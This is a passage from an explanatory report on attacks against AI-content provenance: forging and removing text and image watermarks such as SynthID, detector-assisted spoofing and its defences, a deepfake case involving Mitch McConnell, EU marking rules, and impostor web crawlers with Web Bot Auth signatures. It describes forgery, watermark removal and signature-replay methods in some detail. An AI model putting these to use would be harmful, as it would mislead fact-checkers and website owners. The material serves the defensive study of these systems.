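When the green list depended on three preceding tokens, DE-MARK removed the watermark from none of 100 texts, yet the detector still accepted almost all of its forgeries as watermarked. These results make it hard to judge how much of the watermark's rules the method had learned.

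In MarkSec, stolen watermark rules gave little advantage in removing watermarks when text quality was also considered. Jovanović and colleagues' method removed the watermark from 75% to 88% of the texts in which the detector had found it. But only 41% to 53% of all the texts it rewrote both lost the watermark and kept acceptable quality, compared with 59% to 80% for the best ordinary paraphraser.

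An attacker may also be able to use the detector itself to forge a watermark. Anthropic plans to offer a service that checks text for Claude's watermark, while Digital Trends reports that OpenAI is initially limiting its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Milis and colleagues measured how the success of forgeries depended on the detector's output. When the detector returned only "watermarked" or "not watermarked", forgeries succeeded in at most about 1% of attempts. When it returned a score for every token, the attacker could choose high-scoring words directly, and up to 79% of forgeries succeeded.

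A detector that gives one exact probability for the whole text reveals almost as much as one that shows every token's score. An attacker can change a word, submit the text again and work out that word's contribution from the change in probability. A service that rounded its answers or gave only a verdict would reveal much less. But even a verdict helps an attacker who has already stolen the watermark's rules. When Jovanović and colleagues wrote five forgeries for each prompt and used the detector to help pick the best, nearly all the chosen forgeries passed detection for the SelfHash watermark.

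### Tests for forged watermarks

A forgery made by learning from watermarked text may satisfy the detector and still differ from genuine watermarked text. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2025), Gloaguen and colleagues found that the learned forgeries they studied left statistical traces that a second test could pick up.

An attacker who steals a watermark learns its rules best for word combinations that occur often in the collected texts and has to guess the rest. Forged text should therefore contain more green tokens after familiar combinations than after unfamiliar ones. The real watermark doesn't have this weakness because it uses the key at every position.

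The test's effectiveness against newer attacks is less clear. *RLSpoofer* cites Gloaguen and colleagues' paper, but its conclusions concern success against watermark detectors and do not mention a second test. Li and colleagues counted a forgery as successful if it passed the ordinary detector and the AI grader, and Carmona and colleagues used only the ordinary detector. Their success rates therefore apply to a company that runs no further check. An adaptive attacker could also train a model to avoid the traces, as attackers did with the detectors of adversarial images. A test for learned forgeries offers no protection against piggyback attacks, because in those the model itself chose nearly all the green tokens.

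Another defence is for the company to use several secret keys and pick one at random for each answer, so that the attacker collects texts that follow different rules. With one key and a δ of 2, the watermark multiplies the frequency of green tokens relative to red ones by 7.4. With ten keys, a token that is green under a particular key appears, on average, only about 1.26 times as often as one that is red under it. The attacker needs many more texts to detect so small a difference.

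Jovanović and colleagues suggested in 2024 that using several keys was a possible defence against forgery, but warned that it would produce more false positives. The detector has to check each text against every key, which gives human writing more chances to be flagged as watermarked by accident. Ten tests with a false positive rate of 0.1% each have a combined rate of about 1%. A company can raise the threshold to compensate, but it will then miss more of its own model's text.

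Milis and colleagues tested watermarking with two keys, where the model picks one at random for each token. They first let the attacker see the token scores under both keys. For the green-list watermark, forgery by rephrasing succeeded 39% of the time with two keys, down from 79% with one. But the watermark also became easier to remove, because each key influenced only half the tokens. Replacing 10% of the tokens at random defeated the detector 34% of the time, compared with 8.6% for one key.

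They then proposed publishing a detector for one key and keeping the other secret. In untouched text, both keys should score about equally well, so the company can look for forgeries by calculating

D = S(public) − S(private)

where each S is the text's total score under one key. A forger who can see only the public scores will raise S(public) and leave S(private) almost unchanged, which makes D large. To decide whether D is too large to be chance, the company splits it into the contributions of individual tokens and flips their signs at random many times. If random flips rarely produce a total as large as the real one, the text is probably forged.

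This test caught most forgeries by attackers who pushed the public score as high as they could. Milis and colleagues then tried an adaptive attacker who edits a human text only until it passes the public detector comfortably. The most successful version edited up to 20% of the text and got past both the full detector and the forgery test 44.7% of the time. Pushing the public score further got more texts past the full detector, but the forgery test caught so many of them that overall success fell to 28.8%. All these attacks relied on seeing the public score of every token, which a company does not have to reveal.

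Attackers who learned the rules from a collection of watermarked texts did not need the public detector. They raised the scores under both keys together, which left no imbalance for the forgery test to detect. When each choice depended on two preceding tokens, these attackers forged the watermark in most of their attempts. With three preceding tokens, they succeeded at most 3% of the time, so the longer context did more to stop them than the second key.

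## SynthID and the forging of image watermarks

Google DeepMind's SynthID marks a finished picture by changing its millions of colour values too slightly for anyone to notice. It shares little except its name with SynthID-Text, which influences a model's choice of words. By May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Richardson and Kohli's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026). Fact-checkers now use the mark to expose fakes, so anyone who could forge it might make a genuine photograph look machine-made.

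### Adding and reading the mark

In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe the watermark's general design. One neural network, the encoder, takes a finished picture and returns a nearly identical one that carries the mark. Another, the decoder, takes any picture and returns a score for whether the mark is present. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator.

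Training looks for an encoder f and a decoder g that make the average of this sum as small as possible:

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, τ is a random everyday edit such as cropping or compression, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for failing to detect the mark in an edited picture, and the second for detecting one in an unmarked picture. The visible difference d between the original and the marked picture must stay below ε. A larger ε would make the mark easier to detect but also easier to see. The two networks learn the pattern during training rather than being given one.

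The encoder can also hide a short message, called the payload, which can distinguish between companies that use the same watermark. SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, stores 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel picture. After random edits, the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If the errors were independent and evenly spread, it would recover the whole message from only 57% of pictures (0.9959¹³⁶). The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the most heavily edited pictures and a company can store the message with redundancy.

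For a green-list text watermark, a formula gives the score to expect from unmarked writing. A learned decoder has no such formula, so Gowal and colleagues compare each picture's score with those of n pictures known to be unmarked. If k of them score at least as high, then

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

Flagging a picture only when p is at most 0.001 keeps the false positive rate to 0.1% or less, and requires at least 999 comparison pictures. This guarantee covers pictures that resemble the comparison set, but not a picture that someone has altered to raise its score.

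In tests on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked pictures at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 99.72% when every edit was at its strongest. The best of seven competing models detected 90.62% and 83.37%. Google chose the edits and had developed SynthID to withstand edits of this kind, which may have favoured its own system. The tests involved no attacker, so they don't show how often someone could forge the mark or remove it on purpose.

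Gowal and colleagues treat forgery as a threat because a forged mark could tie a company to an incriminating picture. They train the encoder to make each mark depend on the picture it belongs to, so a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. They also suggest storing a numerical summary of every generated picture and accepting a mark as genuine only if the picture matches a stored summary. A real photograph with a forged mark should match none of them.

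But chance matches become more common as the collection grows. If an unrelated picture had a one in a trillion chance of matching any given summary, a search through 180 billion summaries would produce a false match about 16% of the time. An attacker could also put a match on record by asking the generator to rework the real photograph, much as a malicious teacher could with a student's essay.

Google can update the decoder at any time, but the decoder still has to recognise pictures that earlier encoders marked. A forger who learned to imitate an old version of the watermark might therefore keep forging it after Google had released a better one.

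### Who can check a picture

Google announced SynthID in August 2023. TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* gives the year as 2025, which is when Google announced a website for detecting the watermark (Kohli, *SynthID Detector*, 2025). At first, only selected testers could use the website. In November 2025, Google let everyone check images in its Gemini app (Kohli and Richardson, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, 2025).

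OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images on 19 May 2026 and opened its own public checking tool, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). On 31 July it added audio and let developers connect their software to the tool.

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* reports that the site checks images, video and audio from Google and partners including OpenAI and Nvidia. It returns only "detected" or "not detected" and allows each user about ten checks a day, according to Wprost's *Sprawdzisz, czy zdjęcie stworzyła AI. Google udostępnia wszystkim SynthID Detector*. Google told users the limit is meant to make it harder to test ways of removing the watermark.

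At ten checks a day, an attacker would need 100 days to get 1,000 answers, but could shorten this by opening several accounts or using the other checking tools. The limit also does little to stop someone who only wants to confirm that one altered picture passes.

Google's checking services together receive about a million requests a day. If every request involved an unmarked file and the false positive rate were 0.1%, as in the published tests, about 1,000 requests a day would return false positives. The public detector may use a stricter threshold.

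### The dispute of April 2026

In April 2026 a software developer who calls himself Aloshdenny published code and an article about SynthID. He said he had worked out enough about the watermark to weaken it in generated pictures and insert it into others. He claimed to have needed only 200 pictures from Gemini and no inside access. Weatherbed (2026) reported the claims for The Verge in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* but did not test the code.

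The evidence in Weatherbed's report is stronger for removal than for insertion. It shows one picture before and after treatment, with little visible difference, and the developer says the treated version fools detectors. He conceded that he could not delete the mark, only confuse the decoder until "it gives up", but the effect is the same for anyone who relies on the detector. Weatherbed gives no example of Google's detector finding a mark that had been inserted into a photograph.

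Google spokesperson Myriam Khan replied, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." This doesn't rule out that the tool sometimes removes them, and it doesn't mention insertion. Weatherbed's introduction suggests that Google rejected both claims, but she quotes Google denying only one. Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?* quotes the same statement, along with Google's description of SynthID as robust and effective, which doesn't address insertion either.

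There is some reason to doubt the insertion claim, because if each mark depends on its picture, a pattern learned from one set of pictures should not work on others. But Gowal and colleagues say only that their training minimises the chance of such a transfer. They do not claim to rule it out.

An independent test could settle whether the code can forge the watermark. Testers would take 100 new photographs, confirm that Google's detector finds no mark in them, treat them with the code and submit them again. They would also submit copies with random changes of the same size, to check whether any change that large triggers the detector. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of five or more accidental detections among 100 photographs is less than one in ten million, so even a 5% success rate would be convincing. As with the liveness tests, 299 failures in a row would make a success rate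 above 1% unlikely for that version of the code.

A similar test on newly generated pictures would measure watermark removal. The testers would also have to report how good the pictures looked after treatment. Without Google's cooperation, one person making ten checks a day would need 20 days to check 100 pictures before and after treatment.

### Forgery with few marked pictures

Researchers have reduced what a forger needs. Early attacks averaged many watermarked images to reveal the pattern they shared, which works poorly if the pattern changes between images. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that attackers can seldom collect that many watermarked images. That may be true of a small service, but anyone can ask Gemini or ChatGPT for hundreds of images.

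*WMCopier* (2025) presents an attack that also starts from marked pictures alone. The attacker doesn't need the encoder or decoder, and cannot have their own pictures marked. The attack uses a diffusion model to copy the watermark onto any picture the attacker chooses. The paper tests it mainly on watermarks that, like SynthID, are added to finished pictures.

An attacker may need only one marked picture to remove or forge a watermark. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes a substitute model that guides small pixel changes to do either, without any knowledge of how the watermark works. The researchers designed it to work even when the mark depends on the picture, the protection Gowal and colleagues rely on.

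A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. To add a semantic watermark, the provider hides the mark in that starting noise. To detect it, the provider runs the process backwards and estimates the noise. In a 2025 attack by Müller and colleagues, the forger uses another diffusion model as a stand-in for the provider's and creates a new picture that carries the mark. *SemBind* (2026) assumes that the forger can request pictures from the provider, has at least one marked picture and knows the watermarking method, but not the secret key. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* considers the approach of Müller and colleagues the only one shown to forge semantic watermarks without inside access.

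*SemBind* proposes tying the watermark to what a picture shows, so that it would not match a picture with a different subject. This would probably help less against someone who changed one small but important detail.

None of this work establishes how easily someone could forge SynthID's watermark, because its encoder and decoder are secret and an attack's success rate against one watermark is a poor guide to its success against another. The work does show that secrecy alone is a weak defence, since several of the attacks need only the pictures that a service gives its users. Sharing the watermark with more companies also creates new risks. Gowal and colleagues note that a company that runs the encoder on its own pictures has each picture with and without the mark, and that such pairs make attacks much easier.

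Evidence on removal is more direct. Researchers at the University of Waterloo built UnMarker, which looks for unusual patterns in a picture's frequencies and distorts them. It works without knowledge of the watermark or access to the detector. The university's announcement, *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, says that UnMarker worked more than half the time against several watermarks, including SynthID. It also claims that the tool can remove any AI image watermark, but gives no more precise success rate.

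Even a 50% success rate may be enough for someone who can try several times and check each result with a public detector. UnMarker only removes watermarks, so it can add to the many AI pictures that have none, but it cannot put one on a genuine photograph.

### Two pictures of a senator

A case in July 2026 showed both the watermark's usefulness and its limits. US Senator Mitch McConnell had gone into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had hardly appeared in public since. On 7 July, an X account posted a picture that seemed to show him on life support. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* reports that the fact-checking site Snopes identified it as AI-generated the next day. The watermark was still readable after people had shared screenshots of the picture on Reddit and X, according to TNW.

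Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, traced the picture's watermark to OpenAI's tools and pointed to visual inconsistencies. He found no evidence that the picture showed a real event.

A SynthID mark alone does not show that an image depicts an invented scene. Google's detector reports that a file "was made or edited" with its AI, so a retouched photograph can get the same result as a fabricated one. Someone who wanted to discredit a real photograph could have Google's AI make a trivial change to it and circulate the result. The mark would be genuine, and the forger would not need to understand how it works. Snopes uses SynthID in most of its articles about fake images but does not recommend relying on it alone.

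On 12 July, Mitch McConnell's office released a real photograph of him with his wife, holding a newspaper. Social media users claimed that it was AI-generated or dated from 2023. McCullough (2026) reports in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* that several forensic experts found no evidence of AI generation, and that there was no sign the photograph had appeared online before.

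Someone had also circulated a supposed close-up of the newspaper, full of garbled text. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear In Mitch McConnell's Proof Of Life Photo*, found that AI had generated the close-up. In the real photograph the text is only blurred, and the page layout matches that day's *Washington Post* sports section.

A missing watermark could not have settled this argument, because many generators don't add one. Suppose that half of all AI fakes come from tools that use SynthID, that 95% of those still have a readable mark, and that the detector wrongly finds a mark in 0.1% of genuine photographs. If a fact-checker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a picture is fake, finding a mark should raise that to 99.8%, while finding none should lower it only to 34%.

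Suppose that people forge the mark on 2% of the genuine photographs that reach the fact-checker. A picture with the mark would then be 96% likely to be fake. If they forged it on 20%, the likelihood would fall to 70%. Forgery might be rare among all photographs but common among those that someone has a strong motive to discredit.

Nobody is known to have forged a watermark on the photograph of 12 July. A forged watermark would have given the critics a result from an official detector instead of a crude close-up. The senator's office could have produced the unmarked original, but the critics could have replied that the office had removed the watermark.

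### Signed records and watermarks together

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for signed records of a file's origin and editing history. These records, called Content Credentials, can contain far more detail than a watermark, and their digital signatures make them hard to forge. But they are stored alongside the picture rather than in its pixels, and OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, resizing, changes of file format and screenshots among the things that can destroy them.

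OpenAI uses both a watermark and a record because the watermark often survives when the record does not. An attacker has to remove both, which is harder than removing one. If OpenAI's tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive, and OpenAI's software may or may not have made the picture.

Putting both a watermark and a signed record on AI pictures does much less to prevent forgery. A forger can add only the watermark to a real photograph, and the result looks like an AI picture that lost its record when someone shared it. A fact-checker could require both signals before calling a picture AI-generated, but would then miss most AI pictures that have circulated as screenshots.

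Signing genuine photographs is a better defence. Richardson and Kohli write that Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to attach Content Credentials to pictures in its built-in camera app. If someone adds a watermark to such a photograph, the pixels change and the signature no longer matches. The photographer can then publish the signed original to show what the camera recorded. This works only if the photographer has kept the original and the camera's key is secure. The signature also doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a camera can photograph a screen.

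Fewer records may get lost as platforms begin to support the standard. Richardson and Kohli say that Instagram will start labelling photos and videos that carry a camera's record.

### Marking duties in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this requirement applies from 2 August 2026. *Google rolls out public AI detection tool as watermarking race heats up* (2026) cites the Act as one reason Google released its public detector.

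The article requires the technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible, but it does not mention forgery. One can argue that a mark is unreliable if outsiders can put it on real photographs, but "robust" most naturally means that the mark survives editing. A provider could meet the robustness requirement with a mark that is easy to forge, and a mark that survives editing also allows piggyback attacks.

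A code of practice accompanies these duties, and Google announced on 24 July 2026 that it was signing the code (Massin, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, 2026). Massin, who heads Google's public policy work with the EU institutions, warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to get clear information about what they see.

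## Web crawlers that claim a false name

A web crawler is a program that fetches pages automatically, for example to build a search index or collect text for training an AI model. With each request it sends a line of text called the user-agent header, which gives its name, such as Googlebot or ClaudeBot. Website owners use these names to decide which crawlers may read their pages, but any program can send any name. Someone who wants to copy a site's articles or search it for passwords can therefore use the name of a crawler that the owner trusts. The company that runs the real crawler may then get the blame.

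### What an impostor has to copy

Copying a crawler's name takes no skill. GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors internet scanning, found programs searching websites for password files and cloud access keys under the names of AI crawlers. The name they sent for Anthropic's ClaudeBot matched the real one exactly. They also made 263,849 visits as Google-Extended, which no real crawler uses as its name because it is only a keyword that site owners put in their crawling rules to keep their pages out of Google's AI training.

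A network address is harder to fake. The site sends its reply to the address given in the request, so an impostor who gave someone else's address would not receive the page. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others publish lists of the addresses their crawlers use, and an impostor can pass an exact check against these lists only by controlling a machine at a listed address. GreyNoise traced six of the false names to 824 addresses, none of which was on the impersonated companies' lists.

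Some sites check only whether a request comes from the right network, which is a much weaker test because many crawlers run on machines rented from a cloud company that also rents to other people. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) examines requests from ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and from its impostors. All the genuine requests and more than 99% of the false ones came from the same Microsoft network. Some false requests came from addresses close to those on OpenAI's list, so a hurried administrator could mistake them for official ones.

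Google (2006) recommended another check, which uses the domain name system, the records that link server names to network addresses. The site first looks up the name registered for the visitor's address and checks that the name belongs to Google's crawler domain. Whoever controls an address can register any name for it, so the site also looks up the address registered for that name, which only Google can set, and accepts the visitor if the two addresses match. To pass, an impostor would have to control one of Google's addresses or its domain records.

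A crawler's behaviour can also show that its name is false. Crawlers normally read robots.txt, a file of a site's rules for them. Anthropic's real crawler requested this file more than any other, in 12% of its traffic, but GreyNoise never saw a request for it under the six false names. The requests under those names also shared a fingerprint, a pattern in how a program composes its requests. Over 90 days, GreyNoise saw that fingerprint under more than 1,500 different names.

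An impostor could imitate the first habit by requesting one extra file. But an impostor designed to collect password files still has to request them, just as a malicious PDF still has to contain its script. A program that only copies articles is harder to detect from its behaviour, because it makes much the same requests as a genuine crawler.

### When addresses change

Address checks can also block genuine crawlers. A few years before 2006, Google moved its crawler to new addresses and had trouble alerting all the site owners whose settings listed the old ones. It therefore preferred the domain check to a published list. Google now publishes lists as well, and has updated them daily since March 2025, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication.

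The same article reports that Apple added 4,656 addresses to its crawler's list in a single unannounced update in August 2026. Sites with an older copy of the list were missing two-thirds of the addresses. If Apple spread its requests evenly across them, those sites would have treated two in three genuine requests as false.

No published list of IP addresses can cover an AI agent that runs on its user's own computer, because the agent uses that person's address. Some agents that run in the cloud also avoid recognisable addresses. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found some connecting directly from data centres and others through residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections.

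### How common false names are

Published rates of false crawler names range from under 1% to almost 90%. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), an academic study, took crawlers that used one network at least 90% of the time and treated requests from any other network as probably false. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) uses data from its own customers. DataDome and HUMAN Security both sell protection against bots, so alarming figures help their sales. Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake* covers 14 days on one new website. Its author, Duane Forrester, runs the site and a consultancy in the same field.

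| Measured by | Name claimed | Requests | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* | Googlebot | 9,103 | 0.4% |
| *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* | Baiduspider | 15,132 | 2.5% |
| HUMAN Security | 16 AI crawlers together | not stated | 5.7% |
| HUMAN Security | ChatGPT-User | 12.1 million a day | 16.5% |
| DataDome | PerplexityBot | not stated | almost 2.4% |
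| Search Engine Journal | Googlebot | 799 | 87% |
| Search Engine Journal | AI assistants | 33 | 82% |

The highest rates come from a site that genuine crawlers rarely visited. Forrester's site received about eight genuine and 49 false Googlebot requests a day. A busy site that received the same 49 false requests and 10,000 genuine ones would have a rate of only 0.5%.

The measured rate of false requests also depends on the test. In HUMAN Security's data, about 16.4% of all ChatGPT-User requests were false but came from the usual Microsoft network, and only 0.05% were false and came from elsewhere. A test that checked only the network, as the academic study's did, would have found one false request in 2,000 instead of one in six. The study's figures may be too low for the same reason.

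An exact check can reject genuine requests if the published list of addresses is incomplete. Forrester's test rejected 24 of 36 requests from Perplexity's crawler, but he notes that Perplexity is known to have used unlisted addresses, so some may have been genuine. Some requests that HUMAN Security counted as false may also have been genuine. But the number counted as false stayed close to 2 million a day while verified requests rose and fell with use, which suggests that most of the false ones did not come from ChatGPT.

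Almost all the false requests in HUMAN Security's study used the name ChatGPT-User, so the overall rate of 5.7% is a poor guide to other crawlers. DataDome found much less impersonation about half a year later, in February 2026. The highest rate in its data was almost 2.4%, for PerplexityBot, so the rate for ChatGPT-User must have been lower. The impostors may have stopped, or the two companies' customers may attract different visitors.

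DataDome also sent requests under a false assistant name to 698,214 websites. PPC Land reports that 79.7% of the sites neither blocked nor challenged them. This shows that few sites check the name, but not that the name helped the requests get through, since most public pages are open to everyone.

### Signing each request

Web Bot Auth lets a crawler prove its identity with a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the protocol in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, and Major works for Google, which runs crawlers.

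The crawler's operator publishes its public key in a key directory, usually a file at a standard location on its own website. For each request, the crawler signs a message m with at least these parts:

m = (site visited, key directory, time signed, expiry time, key identifier, protocol tag)

The crawler sends the request with the signature and a list of the parts it signed. The site reconstructs m from the request and fetches the public key from the directory, unless it already has a recent copy. The site accepts the signature if it matches m and has not expired.

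An impostor can name OpenAI's key directory in a request but cannot produce a matching signature without OpenAI's private key. The impostor could publish a key on a different website and sign requests with it, but those signatures would identify that website, not OpenAI. The check does not depend on the visitor's network address, so an operator can move its crawlers to new addresses without getting them blocked.

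The site must use the verified directory to identify the visitor, not the user-agent header. *Web Bot Auth*, from specification.website, points out that the protocol does not require crawlers to sign that header. A program with a valid signature from its own website could still call itself Googlebot in the header.

Sites can also look up keys incorrectly. Suppose a site saved an impostor's public key during an earlier visit, and the impostor now signs a request with the same key but names OpenAI's directory. If the site searches its saved keys by identifier alone, it will find the key, accept the signature and attribute the request to OpenAI. OpenAI could not detect the error, because the site would never consult OpenAI's directory. To prevent this, Meunier and Major require sites to store each key with the directory it came from.

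### Copied requests

Someone who obtains a signed request can send it again with the signature intact. Encryption normally hides requests in transit, so the people who run the site or a server that handles its traffic are best placed to copy one. A dishonest site owner cannot use the copy to impersonate the crawler on another site, because the signature covers the name of the site visited. On the original site, the copy works until the signature expires, and its uses depend on which other parts of the request the crawler signed.

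| Signed besides the site's name | What someone can do with a copy before it expires |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | Send any kind of request for any page, with any content |
| Type of request, such as reading or submitting | Send the same type of request for any page |
| Page | Send any type of request for that page, with any search terms |
| Full address, including search terms | Send any type of request to that exact address |
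| Type, full address and a digest of the content | Repeat the same request |

Meunier and Major require only that crawlers sign the site's name or the full address, and they recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. At one request a second, someone who copied a signature could use it 86,400 times in 24 hours, and on any page of the site if the crawler had signed only the site's name. If the crawler had signed the full address and the signature expired after a minute, the copy would allow only 60 requests, all to that address. But very short expiry times can cause genuine requests to fail if the crawler's and the site's clocks disagree.

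A site can also ask the crawler to include a nonce, a number meant to be used only once, and reject any request that repeats it. This blocks copied requests even before they expire, but the site has to keep a reliable record of the numbers it has seen.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature does not prove that the program is harmless or that the site's owner has allowed it to visit. A company that copies articles without permission can publish a key and sign every request. The site can then recognise and block the company's crawler, but the company can return with a new key directory at another address.

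The signature also does not identify the person using an AI agent. Someone could tell a genuine agent to send spam through a site's contact form, and the agent's signature would still be valid. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on the protocol, but the group's charter, in *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes identifying an agent's user and rating a bot's reputation.

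Chokshi (2025), in *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, likewise says the protocol proves where a request comes from, but not who is behind it or why. Chokshi works for Akamai, which checks these signatures for its customers. He points to a separate protocol, Know Your Agent, that would link an agent to a verified company or user.

A signature also cannot rule out that the key was stolen. A thief with the private key can sign new requests, so the expiry of old ones does not stop them. The operator can remove the public key from its directory, but sites that have saved a copy will accept the stolen key until they refresh it. In an example by Meunier and Major, sites may keep their copy for 24 hours. The protocol has no way for the operator to warn them sooner.

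### A draft standard and partial adoption

Accounts of Web Bot Auth's status disagree, partly because it changed recently. TinyFish described the protocol as an individual draft from June 2026 that the working group had not adopted. That was correct until 1 September, when the group adopted the draft, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The protocol is also based on a general method for signing web requests that is already an approved standard, which adds to the confusion.

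Web Bot Auth is still a draft and could change. The current version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it. The group had aimed to submit a specification for approval by April 2026. In July it discussed a proposal for authenticating bots anonymously, according to the IETF (2026) agenda.

Some operators already sign requests. HUMAN Security reported in 2025 that it was verifying ChatGPT's agent by signature but had to check the separate ChatGPT-User program by address. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that Google signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent, one of its AI agents. Google advises sites to keep checking names, addresses and reverse lookups as well.

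Akamai is working with OpenAI and Amazon's AgentCore on the protocol. According to specification.website, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity publish keys, but publishing keys does not show how many of their requests they sign. PPC Land describes adoption among AI companies as limited.

A missing signature is weak evidence of an impostor when genuine crawlers leave many requests unsigned. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 requests under a crawler's name are genuine, and the operator signs 30% of the genuine ones. Of the 730 unsigned requests, 100 are false, or 14%, compared with 10% of all requests. A site that blocked every unsigned request would block all 100 false requests but also 630 genuine ones. If the operator signed 99% of its requests, the site would block only nine genuine requests, and 92% of the unsigned requests would be false.

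An impostor can therefore leave out the signature and face only the older checks. Meunier and Major advise sites to keep using those checks and to distinguish an invalid signature from one they cannot verify, for example because the key directory is unreachable. Forrester made a similar distinction in his address checks. Of 20 requests that claimed to come from Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, 16 came from addresses with no registered name, so his program classed them as unverifiable rather than false. He concluded that they were false only after he traced the addresses to ordinary rented servers and did not find his site in Common Crawl's public index.
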